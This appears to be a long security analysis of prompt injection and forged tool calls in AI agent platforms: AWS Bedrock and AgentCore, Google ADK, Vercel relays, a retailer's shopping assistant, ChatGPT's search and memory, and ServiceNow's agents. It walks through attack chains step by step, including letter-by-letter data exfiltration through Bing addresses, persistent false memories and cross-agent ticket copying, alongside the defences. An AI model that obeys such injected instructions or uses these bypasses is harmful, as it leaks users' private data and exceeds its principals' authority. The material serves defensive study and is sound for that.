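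The successful test with the guardrail on is also limited evidence. Unit 42 developed its messages against an application without a filter, and describes no attempt to disguise them once the filter was on. A real attacker can reword a refused message and try again. Shafran and colleagues, for example, defeated a perplexity filter by adapting their attack to it. Bedrock's guardrail works differently and may hold up better, but we can't tell from Unit 42's result.

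The result also depends on settings that Unit 42 does not report. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a developer can set the filter to low, medium or high strength, and can have it block attacks or only record them. The filter has two tiers, Classic and Standard, and only Standard covers attempts to extract a model's instructions. Two of the three demonstrations attempted this.

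AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) reports that in the company's own tests, the Standard tier improved recall on prompt attacks by 30 per cent over the Classic tier. Recall is the share of attacks that a filter detects. It cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the Classic tier detected at most 77 per cent (100/1.3) of the attacks and missed at least 23 per cent. If AWS meant percentage points, the Classic tier detected at most 70 per cent and missed at least 30 per cent. AWS does not give the Standard tier's recall on prompt attacks.

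The guardrail could also check Unit 42's attacks because the attacker typed them himself. *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents* states that a guardrail attached to a Bedrock agent checks the user's input and the agent's final answer, but not tool inputs or outputs. In the lamp shop, this guardrail would miss the fraudster's delivery note unless the developer added a check to the lookup tool. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* describes a similar gap in teams of agents, where guardrails on the individual models do not inspect data that agents pass to each other through tools.

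AWS has narrowed this gap in its newer product, Bedrock AgentCore. In June 2026, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* that guardrails there can check the inputs of calls to tools and other agents, and the outputs of the agents' actions. The product that Unit 42 tested is now called Bedrock Agents Classic. According to *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, AWS closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026, while existing customers can keep using it with no planned end date. They will get no new features and no models released after that day, so applications that stay on it will not benefit from any later progress in training models to resist prompt injection.

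AWS describes routing mode as "not straightforward today" on AgentCore. The ready-made harness there also has no direct equivalent of the customisable pre-processing step, so developers who relied on that step have to build a replacement when they move.

### The five questions for Bedrock's two layers

The answers below refer to the energy-management assistant as Unit 42 tested it.

| Question | Router | Supervisor | Solar-panel agent |
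|---|---|---|---|
| Whose text gets in? | The user's | The user's, and the agents' answers | The user's, directly or through the supervisor, and tool results |
| What can it decide? | Which agent takes the request, or whether to escalate it | Which agents to call and what to send them | Which tool to call and with what content |
| Which rights does it hold? | To pass on a request | To send messages to the agents | To create tickets |
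| What is the worst result? | The attacker's text reaches the agent he chose | It describes the team and relays the attacker's text unchanged | A false claim for a refund enters the company's records |
| What stops it? | A guardrail on the user's message | The same guardrail | The same guardrail, or a check inside the ticket tool |

The attacker's instructions pass through the router and the supervisor, but any loss occurs when the agent uses its tool. An attacker gains little by controlling the router if none of the agents behind it can do anything valuable.

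Some common protections for tools fail here because the attacker is the user. In *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, AWS recommends asking the user for confirmation before an agent changes any data. This would help against the delivery note, because an employee who had asked only about late parcels would see a refund she never requested. But whoever wrote the fraudulent ticket would confirm the change. The same guide describes a design in which the model must commit to a plan before it reads any outside text, but AWS acknowledges that this does not work when the user's own prompt is malicious.

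A check inside the tool is more promising, provided it tests the request against facts that the attacker cannot alter in the chat. Unit 42 recommends validating the form and type of every input, but the fraudulent ticket might well pass such a test, since it contains the customer number and text that the tool requires. The tool could take the customer number from the login instead of from the model. The company could also ignore any refund amount in a ticket's text and calculate what it owes from the billing record. Both measures work in either mode, whatever the attacker has learned about the agents.

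## Calls that reach the tools without the front-end model

Unit 42's ticket request had to pass through two models. The supervisor might have reworded it, and the solar-panel agent might have refused it. In August 2026, two security researchers presented flaws that let an attacker write the tool call directly. The harness then executes the call even though no model issued it.

### How a harness can lose track of a call's origin

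Normally, the model returns a structured tool call and the harness executes it. The lamp shop's refund call contains the tool name, the order number and the amount, but nothing that shows who wrote it. If the call arrives as the direct reply to a request the harness just sent to the model, its origin is clear. If the harness reads the call from a stored conversation, it needs other evidence that a model produced it.

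Reading calls from stored conversations lets a harness resume a paused task. For example, an agent may have to wait an hour for a manager to approve a refund. After the approval, the harness loads the conversation, finds the refund call at the end and executes it. Asking the model again would cost money, and the model might return a different call from the one the manager approved. Executing the stored call is safe as long as no outsider can write to the stored conversation.

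Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of a company called Stealth, found that software from AWS, Google and the web development company Vercel ran tool calls without checking where they came from. They named the pattern CoreBreak and presented it on 5 August at Black Hat USA, an annual security conference. According to a comparison in The Hacker News (2026), an attacker needs a different kind of access for each affected product. Four of the flaws have CVE numbers, which identify them in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and CVSS scores, which rate their severity from 0 to 10.

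### AWS: a tool call in the caller's last message

Bedrock AgentCore includes a ready-made harness, which developers use through an API named InvokeHarness. According to AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), if the last message in a request to this API contained a tool call, the harness could run the tool without the model. The attacker had to be an authenticated user. The flaw has a score of 8.6.

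In the lamp shop, the authenticated user would normally be the shop's web server. A customer couldn't use the flaw if the server wrapped her words in a plain text message, but she could if her browser kept the conversation and the server forwarded all the messages unchanged, because she could then turn the last message into a refund call. AWS also supports access tokens for individual callers, and anyone with such a token could have sent the call directly.

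AWS says that an attacker could run only the tools configured on the harness, and that a harness without tools was not exposed. Few real systems may use a harness without tools. *Creating AI Agents in Minutes with AgentCore harness*, a guide by the cloud consultancy Caylent, notes that the agent gets a command line and file operations by default. The AWS bulletin does not specify whether these count as configured tools.

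AWS had fixed the managed service by 31 July 2026. Its servers now reject a request if the caller puts a tool call in the last message, and customers don't have to do anything.

This fix does not cover Strands, the open-source kit on which, according to the researchers, AWS built the AgentCore harness. On 5 August, The Hacker News found that the Python version still had a comparable shortcut. In April, someone proposed removing the shortcut because it could let outsiders inject tool calls, but the proposal was closed in June without being merged. Ingber and Ivgi report that AWS considers this behaviour the customer's responsibility and changed the documentation instead of the code.

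That documentation, Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, now warns that whoever writes such a call chooses both the tool and its arguments. Developers should build the history from their own application's records. If they have to accept history from outside, they should remove tool calls from the end until the last message contains none. Removing only one message is not enough, because the message before it may contain another call.

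AWS also assigns customers much of the responsibility for the managed harness. Its documentation explains that anyone who passes authentication reaches the tools, "which makes caller authorization and input validation a customer responsibility". Customers who run their own agent code on AgentCore without the managed harness get "no server-side protection" against injected tool calls, according to AWS documentation quoted in *CoreBreak*, a blog analysis by trackr.live. *CoreBreak* traces the danger to a small omission in the customer's program, which expects text from the caller but never checks that it is text, so the caller can send structured data instead.

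AWS's position is reasonable because a software kit cannot detect which of a developer's data sources outsiders can write to. But developers remain exposed until they find the warning and act on it. Strands already has a narrower way to resume a task, which restores only a call the agent itself stored before an interruption. Making this the only way to resume a task would protect developers who never read the warning, though it might break some existing applications.

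Removing forged calls still leaves forged tool results, which Strands Agents treats as a separate danger. A forged result doesn't run anything by itself, but if an attacker can add a record showing that the courier lost the parcel for order 4417, the model may take it as real and request a refund.

Some routes around the model are intentional. BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, describes a documented AgentCore function that runs a command alongside the customer's agent without passing it to the model. The command runs with full administrator rights inside the agent's isolated machine. Because the function works as intended, customers have to control who may use it.

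### Google: approvals that nobody gave

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets a developer mark a tool as requiring confirmation. When the model requests such a tool, ADK holds the call and sends an approval request with an identifier. The approver's program sends back a yes with the same identifier, and ADK runs the tool.

The kit did too little to verify that answer. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), it did not check whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether the tool needed confirmation, or whether the arguments matched the original call. An attacker who could write to the session history, the kit's record of the conversation, could therefore approve a call that the model had never made or change the arguments of a genuine one. In the lamp shop, a manager might approve a £40 refund and the kit might pay out £400.

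Google rated this flaw 9.3, the highest score of the four, on the assumption that the attacker needs no login. Trackr.live notes that this depends on how the developer built the application, because the attacker first has to get something into the session history. The score therefore fits an application that lets strangers add to that history, but overstates the danger for one that keeps it on a well-protected server. Google added the missing checks in version 2.5.0 of the Python kit, released on 16 July.

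Companies often add human approval because they do not trust the model's judgement on important actions. As trackr.live points out, an approval record from before the repair could not prove on its own that the approved call was the one that ran. Most of those records are probably accurate, but a shop investigating a disputed refund from that time should also check what the payment provider paid.

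Version 2.5.0 also fixed a flaw in a mode that lets a paused agent resume its work. In this mode, the kit had accepted tool calls inside messages written by the user and could run them without the model, much as the AWS harness did. It now rejects such calls. The flaw has no CVE number of its own. The researchers told The Hacker News that Google issued a number only for the forged approvals because they affect the default configuration, whereas the resumable mode is newer and off by default. A company that searches its systems only for CVE numbers could miss this flaw.

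### Vercel: a process with the right words in its command line

Two of Vercel's packages connect applications to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The agent works in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the programs in it away from the rest of the system. Some tools, such as those that look up passwords or publish a new version of a website, stay outside the sandbox, and a small program called a relay passes the agent's calls to them.

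The relay checked the command line of the process that sent a call, meaning the text used to start that process, and accepted the call if it contained the location of an approved helper script. Hostile code in the sandbox could pass this check and use the outside tools without any request from the model.

NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, on the Codex package, and *CVE-2026-64651 Detail*, on the OpenCode package, list the same conditions for an attack. The system must run Linux, a session must be active with at least one tool outside the sandbox, and untrusted code must already be running inside the sandbox. That code might arrive in a build script or a dependency, which is a package of other people's code that a project uses. The flaw lets an attacker whose code is already in the sandbox do damage outside it.

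Both flaws score 6.3, or medium. That is lower than AWS's score of 8.6 partly because an attacker needs access to the machine, since the entries rate the possible damage to other systems as high. AWS's score assumes no damage beyond the vulnerable system, according to the details that trackr.live reproduces, but tools on AgentCore can also act on other companies' services. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which flaw could do the most harm in a particular business.

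Vercel published fixed versions of both packages on 10 July, 1.0.29 for Codex and 1.0.28 for OpenCode. Developers should check the package name as well as the CVE number, because the description in the Codex entry mistakenly names the OpenCode package.

### Why prompts and guardrails have no effect

A system prompt is text that a model reads, so it can influence a tool call only if the model decides whether to make the call. The lamp shop may have instructed its agent never to refund more than the purchase price, and the model may always follow this rule, but a forged call for £400 bypasses it because no model processes the request. A forged call also bypasses safety training and any guardrail that checks only the model's inputs and outputs. Bedrock's guardrail stopped Unit 42's messages because they were being sent to a model. A check between the harness and the tool could still catch a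 forged call.

A forged call is also more reliable than a prompt injection, because a harness with one of these flaws should accept the same call whenever the conditions are met, however capable the model is. But a vendor can close such a flaw completely by correcting the code.

An attacker who calls the tools directly needs to know each tool's name and the format of its arguments, because no model turns a plain-language request into a valid call. Tool descriptions like those Unit 42 extracted would therefore be more useful to them than to someone using prompt injection.

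### Tying each call to a recorded request

Vercel's fix ties calls to the model most directly. The new relay accepts a call only if the software has just detected the model requesting it. Each authorisation covers one tool with one exact input, expires quickly and works once. Google's kit now compares an approval with the original call in the session history. AWS's servers don't make this comparison, but they reject the caller's tool calls before the harness can treat them as the model's.

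Vercel had fixed a related weakness in its main development kit in June, crediting Anthropic's security team and Anthropic's Claude model. The weakness let a user's browser forge the approval of a tool call. According to The Hacker News, developers can now have the server sign approvals with a secret key, so a browser without the key cannot produce a valid signature for a changed refund. Developers have to turn this signing on.

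These repairs establish that a model requested the call, but not that it should have. If the lamp shop's agent follows the instructions in the fraudster's delivery note, the resulting refund request does come from the model and would pass all the new checks. Comparing a call with the session history also fails if an attacker can alter the original call recorded there.

Companies can also search their logs for forged calls. trackr.live recommends looking for tool runs with no model request before them in the same turn. The blog gives a simple version of this search and warns that it would miss a forged call that follows a genuine one. Flagging every tool call in a caller's message would cause too many false alarms, because AgentCore also lets a customer's own program run a tool and send back the call with its result. Missing log entries can also cause false alarms.

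The vendors' advisories confirm the flaws, so CoreBreak is better supported than a claim made only by a security firm. The advisories don't cover how many applications were exposed or whether anyone used the flaws before they were fixed. Ingber and Ivgi have not published their attack code. In their talk's title, as listed by the security vendor Straiker, they promised a way to steal credentials through agents. The public entries support this most clearly for Vercel, where the exposed tools could include ones that look up secrets.

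### A retailer's search field with less filtering

An attacker may also avoid a front-end check by using another entrance to the same system. In July 2026, Rein Security described such a case in the shopping assistant of a large retailer, which it did not name for legal reasons. The only evidence is the firm's own account, as reported in SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*. Rein Security argues for monitoring agents while they run, so the finding supports its business.

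The assistant appeared to have a filter that classified the intent of each chat message and kept conversations to shopping. The app's search field led to the same assistant with less filtering, so the researchers used the search field as their main way in.

Rein Security describes five stages. The researchers first used the product-comparison feature, which could fetch outside websites, to make the assistant read a page they controlled. They next noticed the difference between search and chat, and then got the assistant to reveal parts of its instructions and information about its tools. They used this information to write an input that, by their account, ran a program of their choice on the agent's back end. Finally, they found keys for Google Maps in the app's decrypted traffic.

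The claim that a program ran on the back end is by far the most serious of these. The published account does not explain what the program could access, and outsiders cannot repeat the test without knowing which retailer was tested. The map keys have little to do with the agent, since the researchers found them in the mobile app's traffic. Unlike the forged calls in CoreBreak, the attack needed a model to process hostile text.

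Rein Security reasonably concludes that filters around a model are not enough, because they cannot observe the tool calls that follow an accepted message. The search field had a simpler problem, since the retailer did not apply its existing filter equally to every input. Checking all messages where chat and search meet would have closed this gap, though it would not have checked the pages that the assistant fetched later. The firm reported its findings to the retailer on 13 March 2026 and said the flaws were still there on 16 July.

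### The five questions for both cases

The answers for CoreBreak describe the products before the repairs.

| Question | AWS's harness | Google's ADK | Vercel's relay | Retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose text gets in? | An authenticated caller's | That of anyone who can write to the session history | That of hostile code in the sandbox | Any shopper's, and text from outside websites |
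| What can the part decide? | It runs the tool and arguments the caller chose | It runs the call named in a forged approval or user message | It passes on whatever call the code makes | Which pages to fetch and which tools to use |
| Which rights does it hold? | Those of the configured tools | Those of the tools it can run | Those of the tools outside the sandbox | Access to web content and a back end, with unpublished limits |
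| What is the worst result? | Any action the tools allow | A sensitive action without real approval | Stolen secrets or changes to a live website | An attacker's program on the back end, according to Rein Security |
| What stops it? | Rejecting tool calls written by the caller | Matching each approval to the original call, and rejecting users' tool calls | A one-time authorisation for each call | Equal filtering of every input, and limits on the tools |

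A limit on the credential, like the one on the lamp shop's payment key, works against both kinds of attack because it applies no matter how the call reached the tool.

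## Web search in ChatGPT: a poisoned page reaches the front-end model

The retailer's assistant read outside pages itself. In 2025, ChatGPT seems to have left this to a second model that had no access to the user's private data. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) describes how instructions on a web page still reached the first model and made it leak that data. Tenable, which sells security software, inferred this arrangement from ChatGPT's standing instructions and its answers, so the details may be wrong.

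### Two models with unequal access

The model that talks to the user, which Tenable calls ChatGPT, had two relevant tools. The memory tool saved facts about the user that she asked it to save or that the model classed as important. ChatGPT received these memories along with its standing instructions in every later conversation. The web tool could run a search or open a page. A search returned a list of sites with short extracts, and ChatGPT opened some of the pages if the extracts did not answer the question.

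ChatGPT opened a page by calling a second model, SearchGPT, which read the page and returned a report. ChatGPT then either gave the user this report unchanged or reworked it first. ChatGPT therefore acted as a supervisor and SearchGPT as a back-end agent.

Tenable's evidence for a second model is that the AI called itself SearchGPT while browsing and did not follow a saved memory to use emojis in every reply. A single model given different instructions and less context while browsing might behave the same way. Whether there are one or two models makes little difference to the attack, because a model can only leak what is in its input.

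Suppose ChatGPT has saved a memory that a user gets migraines, and she asks it to summarise a blog post about reading lamps. A stranger has left a comment under the post with instructions to reveal whatever the model knows about the reader. SearchGPT, rather than ChatGPT, reads the comment, and it may well follow the instructions, since Tenable found ChatGPT extremely susceptible to prompt injection while browsing. But SearchGPT does not have the user's memories or conversation, so it can do little worse than write a misleading summary or add a link to a fraudulent site.

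### How a report becomes an instruction

The separation limited what SearchGPT could read, but not what it could write, and ChatGPT read its reports. Tenable's researchers exploited this in five steps:

1. The attacker posts a comment that tells SearchGPT to end its summary with a second set of instructions, meant for ChatGPT.
2. The user asks for a summary. SearchGPT reads the page and writes an ordinary summary, followed by the second set of instructions.
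3. This answer enters the conversation. A bug in the way ChatGPT's website displayed blocks of code keeps the instructions off the screen, so the user sees only the summary.
4. The user asks a follow-up question, such as which lamp is the dimmest. ChatGPT now receives the whole conversation, including the hidden instructions, together with her memories.
5. ChatGPT follows the instructions and adds images to its reply. Loading these images sends private data to the attacker's server.

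Tenable calls this technique conversation injection. It works because the instructions now appear in ChatGPT's side of the conversation, as if ChatGPT had written them. Training a model to distrust web pages probably helps less here, because the text no longer looks like part of a web page. The harnesses in CoreBreak had a related fault in that they ran stored tool calls without checking who had written them.

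### One web page for each letter

For the fifth step, an attacker would normally put the secret into a web address that the model requests. OpenAI tried to prevent this with a check called url_safe, which examined links and images before ChatGPT displayed them.

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) explains that the check always accepted bing.com addresses. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gives each search result a bing.com address that forwards the visitor to the site. Anyone whose site appeared in Bing therefore had a trusted address that led to it.

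Nobody can alter these forwarding addresses, so an attacker cannot add a secret to them. Tenable got around this by getting Bing to list a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. To send the word "migraine", ChatGPT would display eight images, one for each letter, and the attacker's server would record the requests. This is too slow for long documents but fast enough for a diagnosis or a surname.

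### Memories that outlast the conversation

The hidden instructions affect only the conversation that contains them. To make the effect last, the researchers used SearchGPT's answer to get ChatGPT to save a new memory. Tenable reported this to OpenAI in December 2024 (*OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*).

In the demonstration, the false memory stated that the user wanted every reply to include the hidden leak. ChatGPT then sent out private data whenever she wrote a message in any conversation. Deleting the blog comment would not have helped, because her account now held a copy of the instruction. That copy was placed beside OpenAI's own standing instructions, whereas the original had been in a stranger's comment. An attentive user might have noticed the only visible sign, a "Memory updated" notice.

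Radware, another security company, similarly planted rules in ChatGPT's long-term memory that triggered hidden actions whenever someone used the agent. OpenAI released a fix on 16 December 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Other AI agents are also at risk. *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* (Pal, 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack that plants false memories in AI agents to influence their later answers and actions. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a warning from the security company Forcepoint that an agent may store hidden web text as a fact and rely on it weeks later in an unrelated task.

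### Three ways in

The blog comment attack works only if the user asks for the page that contains the comment. The attacker must be able to write on the site but doesn't have to own it. Tenable warns that attackers could put such comments on popular blogs and news sites, but it tested only blogs it had set up itself. Moderators on a real site might delete the comment before anyone asked for a summary.

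When ChatGPT finds a poisoned page through search, the user only has to ask a question. Tenable built a site about an invented team called the LLM Ninjas and asked ChatGPT about them. *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how the site recognised OpenAI's crawler by technical details of its requests and sent it hostile instructions, while everyone else, including Bing, got a harmless page. Someone checking the site in an ordinary browser would therefore not have seen the instructions. The test was easier than a real attack because few other pages compete for searches about an invented team, whereas a page about reading lamps would have to outrank those of shops and magazines.

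The third route is a link to ChatGPT with a prompt in its address. When the user clicked it, ChatGPT submitted the prompt as if she had typed it. The attacker's text went directly to the front-end model, so the separation from SearchGPT gave no protection. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) adds that the link could also turn on search and select the model, so an attacker could choose a model without having to fool a router. The prompt could also ask for a summary of a hostile page, starting the first attack without any request from the user. Tenable rated this flaw high severity, and the url_safe, search and memory flaws medium.

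### What worked on GPT-5, and what OpenAI fixed

Tenable did most of its research on GPT-4o. *HackedGPT* suggests at the start that all seven findings also apply to GPT-5, but says at the end only that "several" still worked. Tenable demonstrated a summary with a phishing link, the theft of private data through a blog comment, and the attack through search on GPT-5. It demonstrated the memory attack only on GPT-4o.

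| Finding | Used in a GPT-5 demonstration? | Specific fix that Tenable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions on a page the user asks for | Yes | None |
| Instructions on a page found by search | Yes | None |
| Link that submits a prompt | No | Protection against automatic submission, July 2025 |
| Bing addresses that pass url_safe | Yes | A general improvement to the check, July 2025 |
| Conversation injection | Yes | None |
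| Text hidden in code blocks | Yes | None |
| Memory injection | No | None |

OpenAI took nearly three months to fix the link. Tenable reported it on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI announced on 30 April that all users had the fix. A week later, Tenable found that the problem persisted. On 11 July, OpenAI replied that it had added a protection based on information the browser sends about where a request came from. It had also improved url_safe, but the bypass through Bing evidently still worked, because Tenable used it on GPT-5, released in August.

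Tenable says it worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws but does not specify which ones, and neither does SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features*. The advisories on memory, search and url_safe describe the flaws as unfixed, but their timelines end in March 2025, so they are not evidence that the same attacks work today.

Tenable also gives no success rates. OpenAI has published a success rate for a different attack from 2025, in which outside researchers hid instructions in an email. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the attack worked in half of the tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research her emails.

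### OpenAI's defences in 2026

OpenAI now puts much of its effort into controlling what data leaves ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) explains that a list of trusted sites is not enough, because a trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere. Tenable had exploited this weakness, though the post does not mention the firm. Under the new rule, ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user.

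This should stop an address that contains a secret, since the crawler is unlikely to have seen it before. It may not stop Tenable's alphabet, because all 26 addresses can be public in advance and the order of the requests encodes the secret. The post does not discuss this trick.

In March, OpenAI described a broader aim for the protection, now called Safe Url. It is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, and then block the request or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses. But it doubts that filters can catch well-developed attacks, because recognising one can be as hard as recognising a lie. The company compares an agent to a customer-service worker whose employer limits the refunds she can give because customers will sometimes deceive her.

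Users can also turn on Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced for organisations in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts in June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It restricts browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off images from the web, which should block the route that Tenable used to send data out. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* states that hostile instructions can still appear in a stored page and affect an answer. The mode also leaves the memory feature unchanged, so it does not by itself remove a false memory. Researchers at the security company Check Point later found a way around the mode, and OpenAI has patched the flaw, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

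A test in spring 2026 showed that web pages could still influence what ChatGPT told the user. In *ChatGPhish*, researchers at Permiso, which sells identity security, used a Firefox feature that sends the open page to ChatGPT for a summary. The browser supplied the page's text, so the attack did not depend on SearchGPT. ChatGPT summarized the page normally, then added a fake account warning with the attacker's link or QR code.

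ChatGPT also loaded the attacker's images automatically. This revealed the reader's IP address and the time of the answer, but no memories or chats. Safe Url may have had nothing to detect, because the image addresses were fixed and contained nothing from the conversation. OpenAI's bug-reporting programme could not reproduce the problem in Permiso's first report, and eventually marked the second as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso does not report a fix.

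OpenAI's posts on these defences do not mention SearchGPT, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT still divides the work this way. Tenable's results also predate the move to GPT-6. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that the company considers some of these attacks likely to remain possible.

### The valuable data at the front

In ChatGPT, the attacker's text moved from SearchGPT to the front-end model, whereas in the Bedrock team it moved from the chat window to a back-end agent with a useful tool. SearchGPT was exposed to the web but had little worth stealing, while the front-end model had the memories, the conversation and a way to send data out. A reviewer who checked only SearchGPT's permissions would have judged it nearly harmless. To find this attack, a developer has to trace outside text through every summary and saved memory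 to each model that later reads it.

The front end may become even more valuable to attackers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the Atlas browser's agent mode as a "higher-value target" because it lets ChatGPT click and type in the user's browser. Ordinary software flaws can expose the same data. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* describes a flaw in the ChatGPT website's code that let an attacker read a user's private chats after she opened a shared link. OpenAI fixed the flaw at the end of October 2026.

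The answers to the five questions describe the arrangement as Tenable inferred it in 2025.

| Question | SearchGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Whose text gets in? | That of anyone who can write on a page it reads | The user's, that of whoever made a link she clicks, and SearchGPT's answers |
| What can it decide? | What to report about the page | What to answer, which pages to open and what to remember |
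| Which rights does it hold? | To read web pages | To use the conversation and memories, save new memories and display links and images |
| What is the worst result? | A false answer, a phishing link or instructions for ChatGPT | A leak of private data that continues in later conversations |
| What stops it? | Resistance to injection from training, which failed in the tests | Treating SearchGPT's answers as untrusted, checking outgoing requests and confirming new memories |

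Asking the user for confirmation would help here, as it would against the lamp shop's delivery note, because the attacker is not the user. If ChatGPT showed the woman with the migraines the exact text of a new memory before saving it, she would have a good chance of noticing an instruction she had never given.

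## Connectors to business software: ServiceNow's agents and the Salesloft Drift theft

SearchGPT had the same narrow access for every ChatGPT user, but agents in business software often take on the access of the person who starts them. A hidden instruction that fails when a trainee's agent reads it may therefore succeed later when an administrator's agent reads it.

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run their help desks, where employees file tickets about problems such as a broken laptop and IT staff work through them. Its AI features, called Now Assist, include ready-made agents that sort tickets and update records. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security for business software, described an attack on these agents. Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of security research, had used one ticket to obtain the contents of another that the first ticket's author wasn't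 allowed to open.

### From one ticket to another

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only the administrator could use. The weaker one read incident tickets and summarised them so that they could go into categories. The stronger one could read, create and update records in every table that holds tickets or similar tasks. He then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but could not read other people's. The attack had six steps:

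1. The ordinary user files a ticket. The description tells any agent that reads it to copy in the text of a second ticket before doing its real job, and to find another agent if it cannot do this alone.
2. The administrator asks the weaker agent to categorise the new ticket.
3. The weaker agent reads the description and treats the instruction as part of its task. It has no tool for changing records, so it asks for help.
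4. ServiceNow's orchestrator looks for a suitable agent and finds the stronger one.
5. The stronger agent reads the second ticket and writes its contents into the first.
6. The ordinary user opens his own ticket and reads them.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. As with the lamp shop's delivery note, a filter on the chat window would have received only a routine request.

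In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to make an agent give a user the administrator role. Where the system could send email, he also emailed the contents of records outside the system. AppOmni does not report how many attempts any of these attacks took.

### Whose rights the agent uses

ServiceNow gives each user one or more roles, and access control lists specify which roles an action requires. One of these lists blocked the ordinary user from accessing the second ticket, but the stronger agent could access it because it was running as the administrator.

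ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* calls this setting "dynamic user" and gives it as the default. An agent runs with the identity of whoever started it, and any agent it starts inherits that identity. In Costello's test, the administrator's rights passed to the weaker agent and from there to the stronger one. At each step the software checked whether the administrator could read or change the ticket involved, and correctly found that she could. It did not check whose idea it was to copy the ticket, so the agents became confused deputies even though every access rule worked.

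The channel was limited to the administrator, but according to ServiceNow's documentation, such limits only determine who can start an agent and don't affect what the agent can access once it runs. In the test, the limit made matters worse, because any agent that read the hostile ticket was certain to have an administrator's rights.

Inherited rights do give good protection against an attacker who talks to the agent himself. If the ordinary user had been able to type the same instruction to the stronger agent, it would have run with his rights and been unable to open the second ticket. ServiceNow also offers a fixed identity, the "AI user", whose roles stay the same whoever starts the agent. The company suggests it for agents that need more rights than the people using them. The choice of identity determines which rights an attacker can exploit:

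| The agent's identity | If the attacker types to the agent | If the attacker plants text in a record |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited from whoever starts it | The attacker's own rights | The rights of whoever has the agent read the record |
| Fixed, with many roles | The agent's many roles | The agent's many roles |
| Fixed, with few roles | The agent's few roles | The agent's few roles |

A fixed identity with few roles is the safest of these, but it suits only an agent with a narrow job, such as categorising tickets. That agent has to read tickets and fill in one field. Under ServiceNow's rules, a dynamic-user agent that the categorising agent recruits should inherit its narrow identity, and would then be unable to overwrite a ticket's description.

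Inheritance also depends on the platform correctly identifying who started a task. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* describes another flaw Costello found in ServiceNow's AI software, which let someone without a login impersonate another user. ServiceNow patched it in October 2025 and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to CyberScoop. An attacker who can impersonate an administrator doesn't need to plant a ticket and wait for a real administrator to have an agent read it.

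### Three defaults, and a reply that nothing was broken

Three default settings let the weaker agent call the stronger one. First, the language model supported agent discovery, ServiceNow's name for letting agents find and call each other outside a fixed workflow. Customers could choose ServiceNow's own model or one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it. Second, agents that a customer published to the same chat channel automatically joined one team, whose members could call each other. Third, each newly published agent was marked as discoverable.

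AppOmni says that customers often do not realise their agents share a team, and that most platform administrators have never heard of the components that connect the agents. A customer might therefore add a harmless agent that sorts tickets, and months later a powerful one that edits records, without deciding that the first should be able to call the second.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello partly agrees. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, he says the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" and attributes it to default options.

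ServiceNow's reply is accurate, because every component worked as designed. It also strengthens Costello's evidence. AppOmni (2025) had a reason to exaggerate, because it launched a product to detect such attacks on ServiceNow in the same month, but ServiceNow did not dispute how its agents behaved. The reply is weaker as a defence of the default settings. Anyone in a company can file a ticket, so agents that read tickets are constantly exposed to text from people with few rights. ServiceNow grouped these agents with agents that can change records, and left each customer to notice the combination. AWS took a similar position on stored tool calls in Strands, though there the developer at least writes the code that loads the conversation.

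### What would have stopped the copying

The attack also needed tools that run without approval, so AppOmni's main recommendation is to put every tool that changes records or sends email into supervised mode, in which a person has to approve each action. An administrator who had asked only for a ticket's category would then see a request to overwrite the ticket's description with text from a different ticket. She would probably refuse the request if she read it, but she might not read it on a busy help desk where agents propose hundreds of legitimate changes a day.

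ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists a setting that removes supervision from a whole workflow, so all its tools run automatically. The setting is off by default, and AppOmni advises customers to check that nobody has turned it on.

Putting the agents in separate teams would have stopped this attack without anyone having to read a request. If the weaker agent's team contains only ticket-sorting agents, the orchestrator cannot find a stronger one. AppOmni acknowledges that an attacker could still misuse any tools that remain in the team. Administrators can also set the router in ServiceNow's chat assistant never to bring in agents, but then the chat's users lose access to them.

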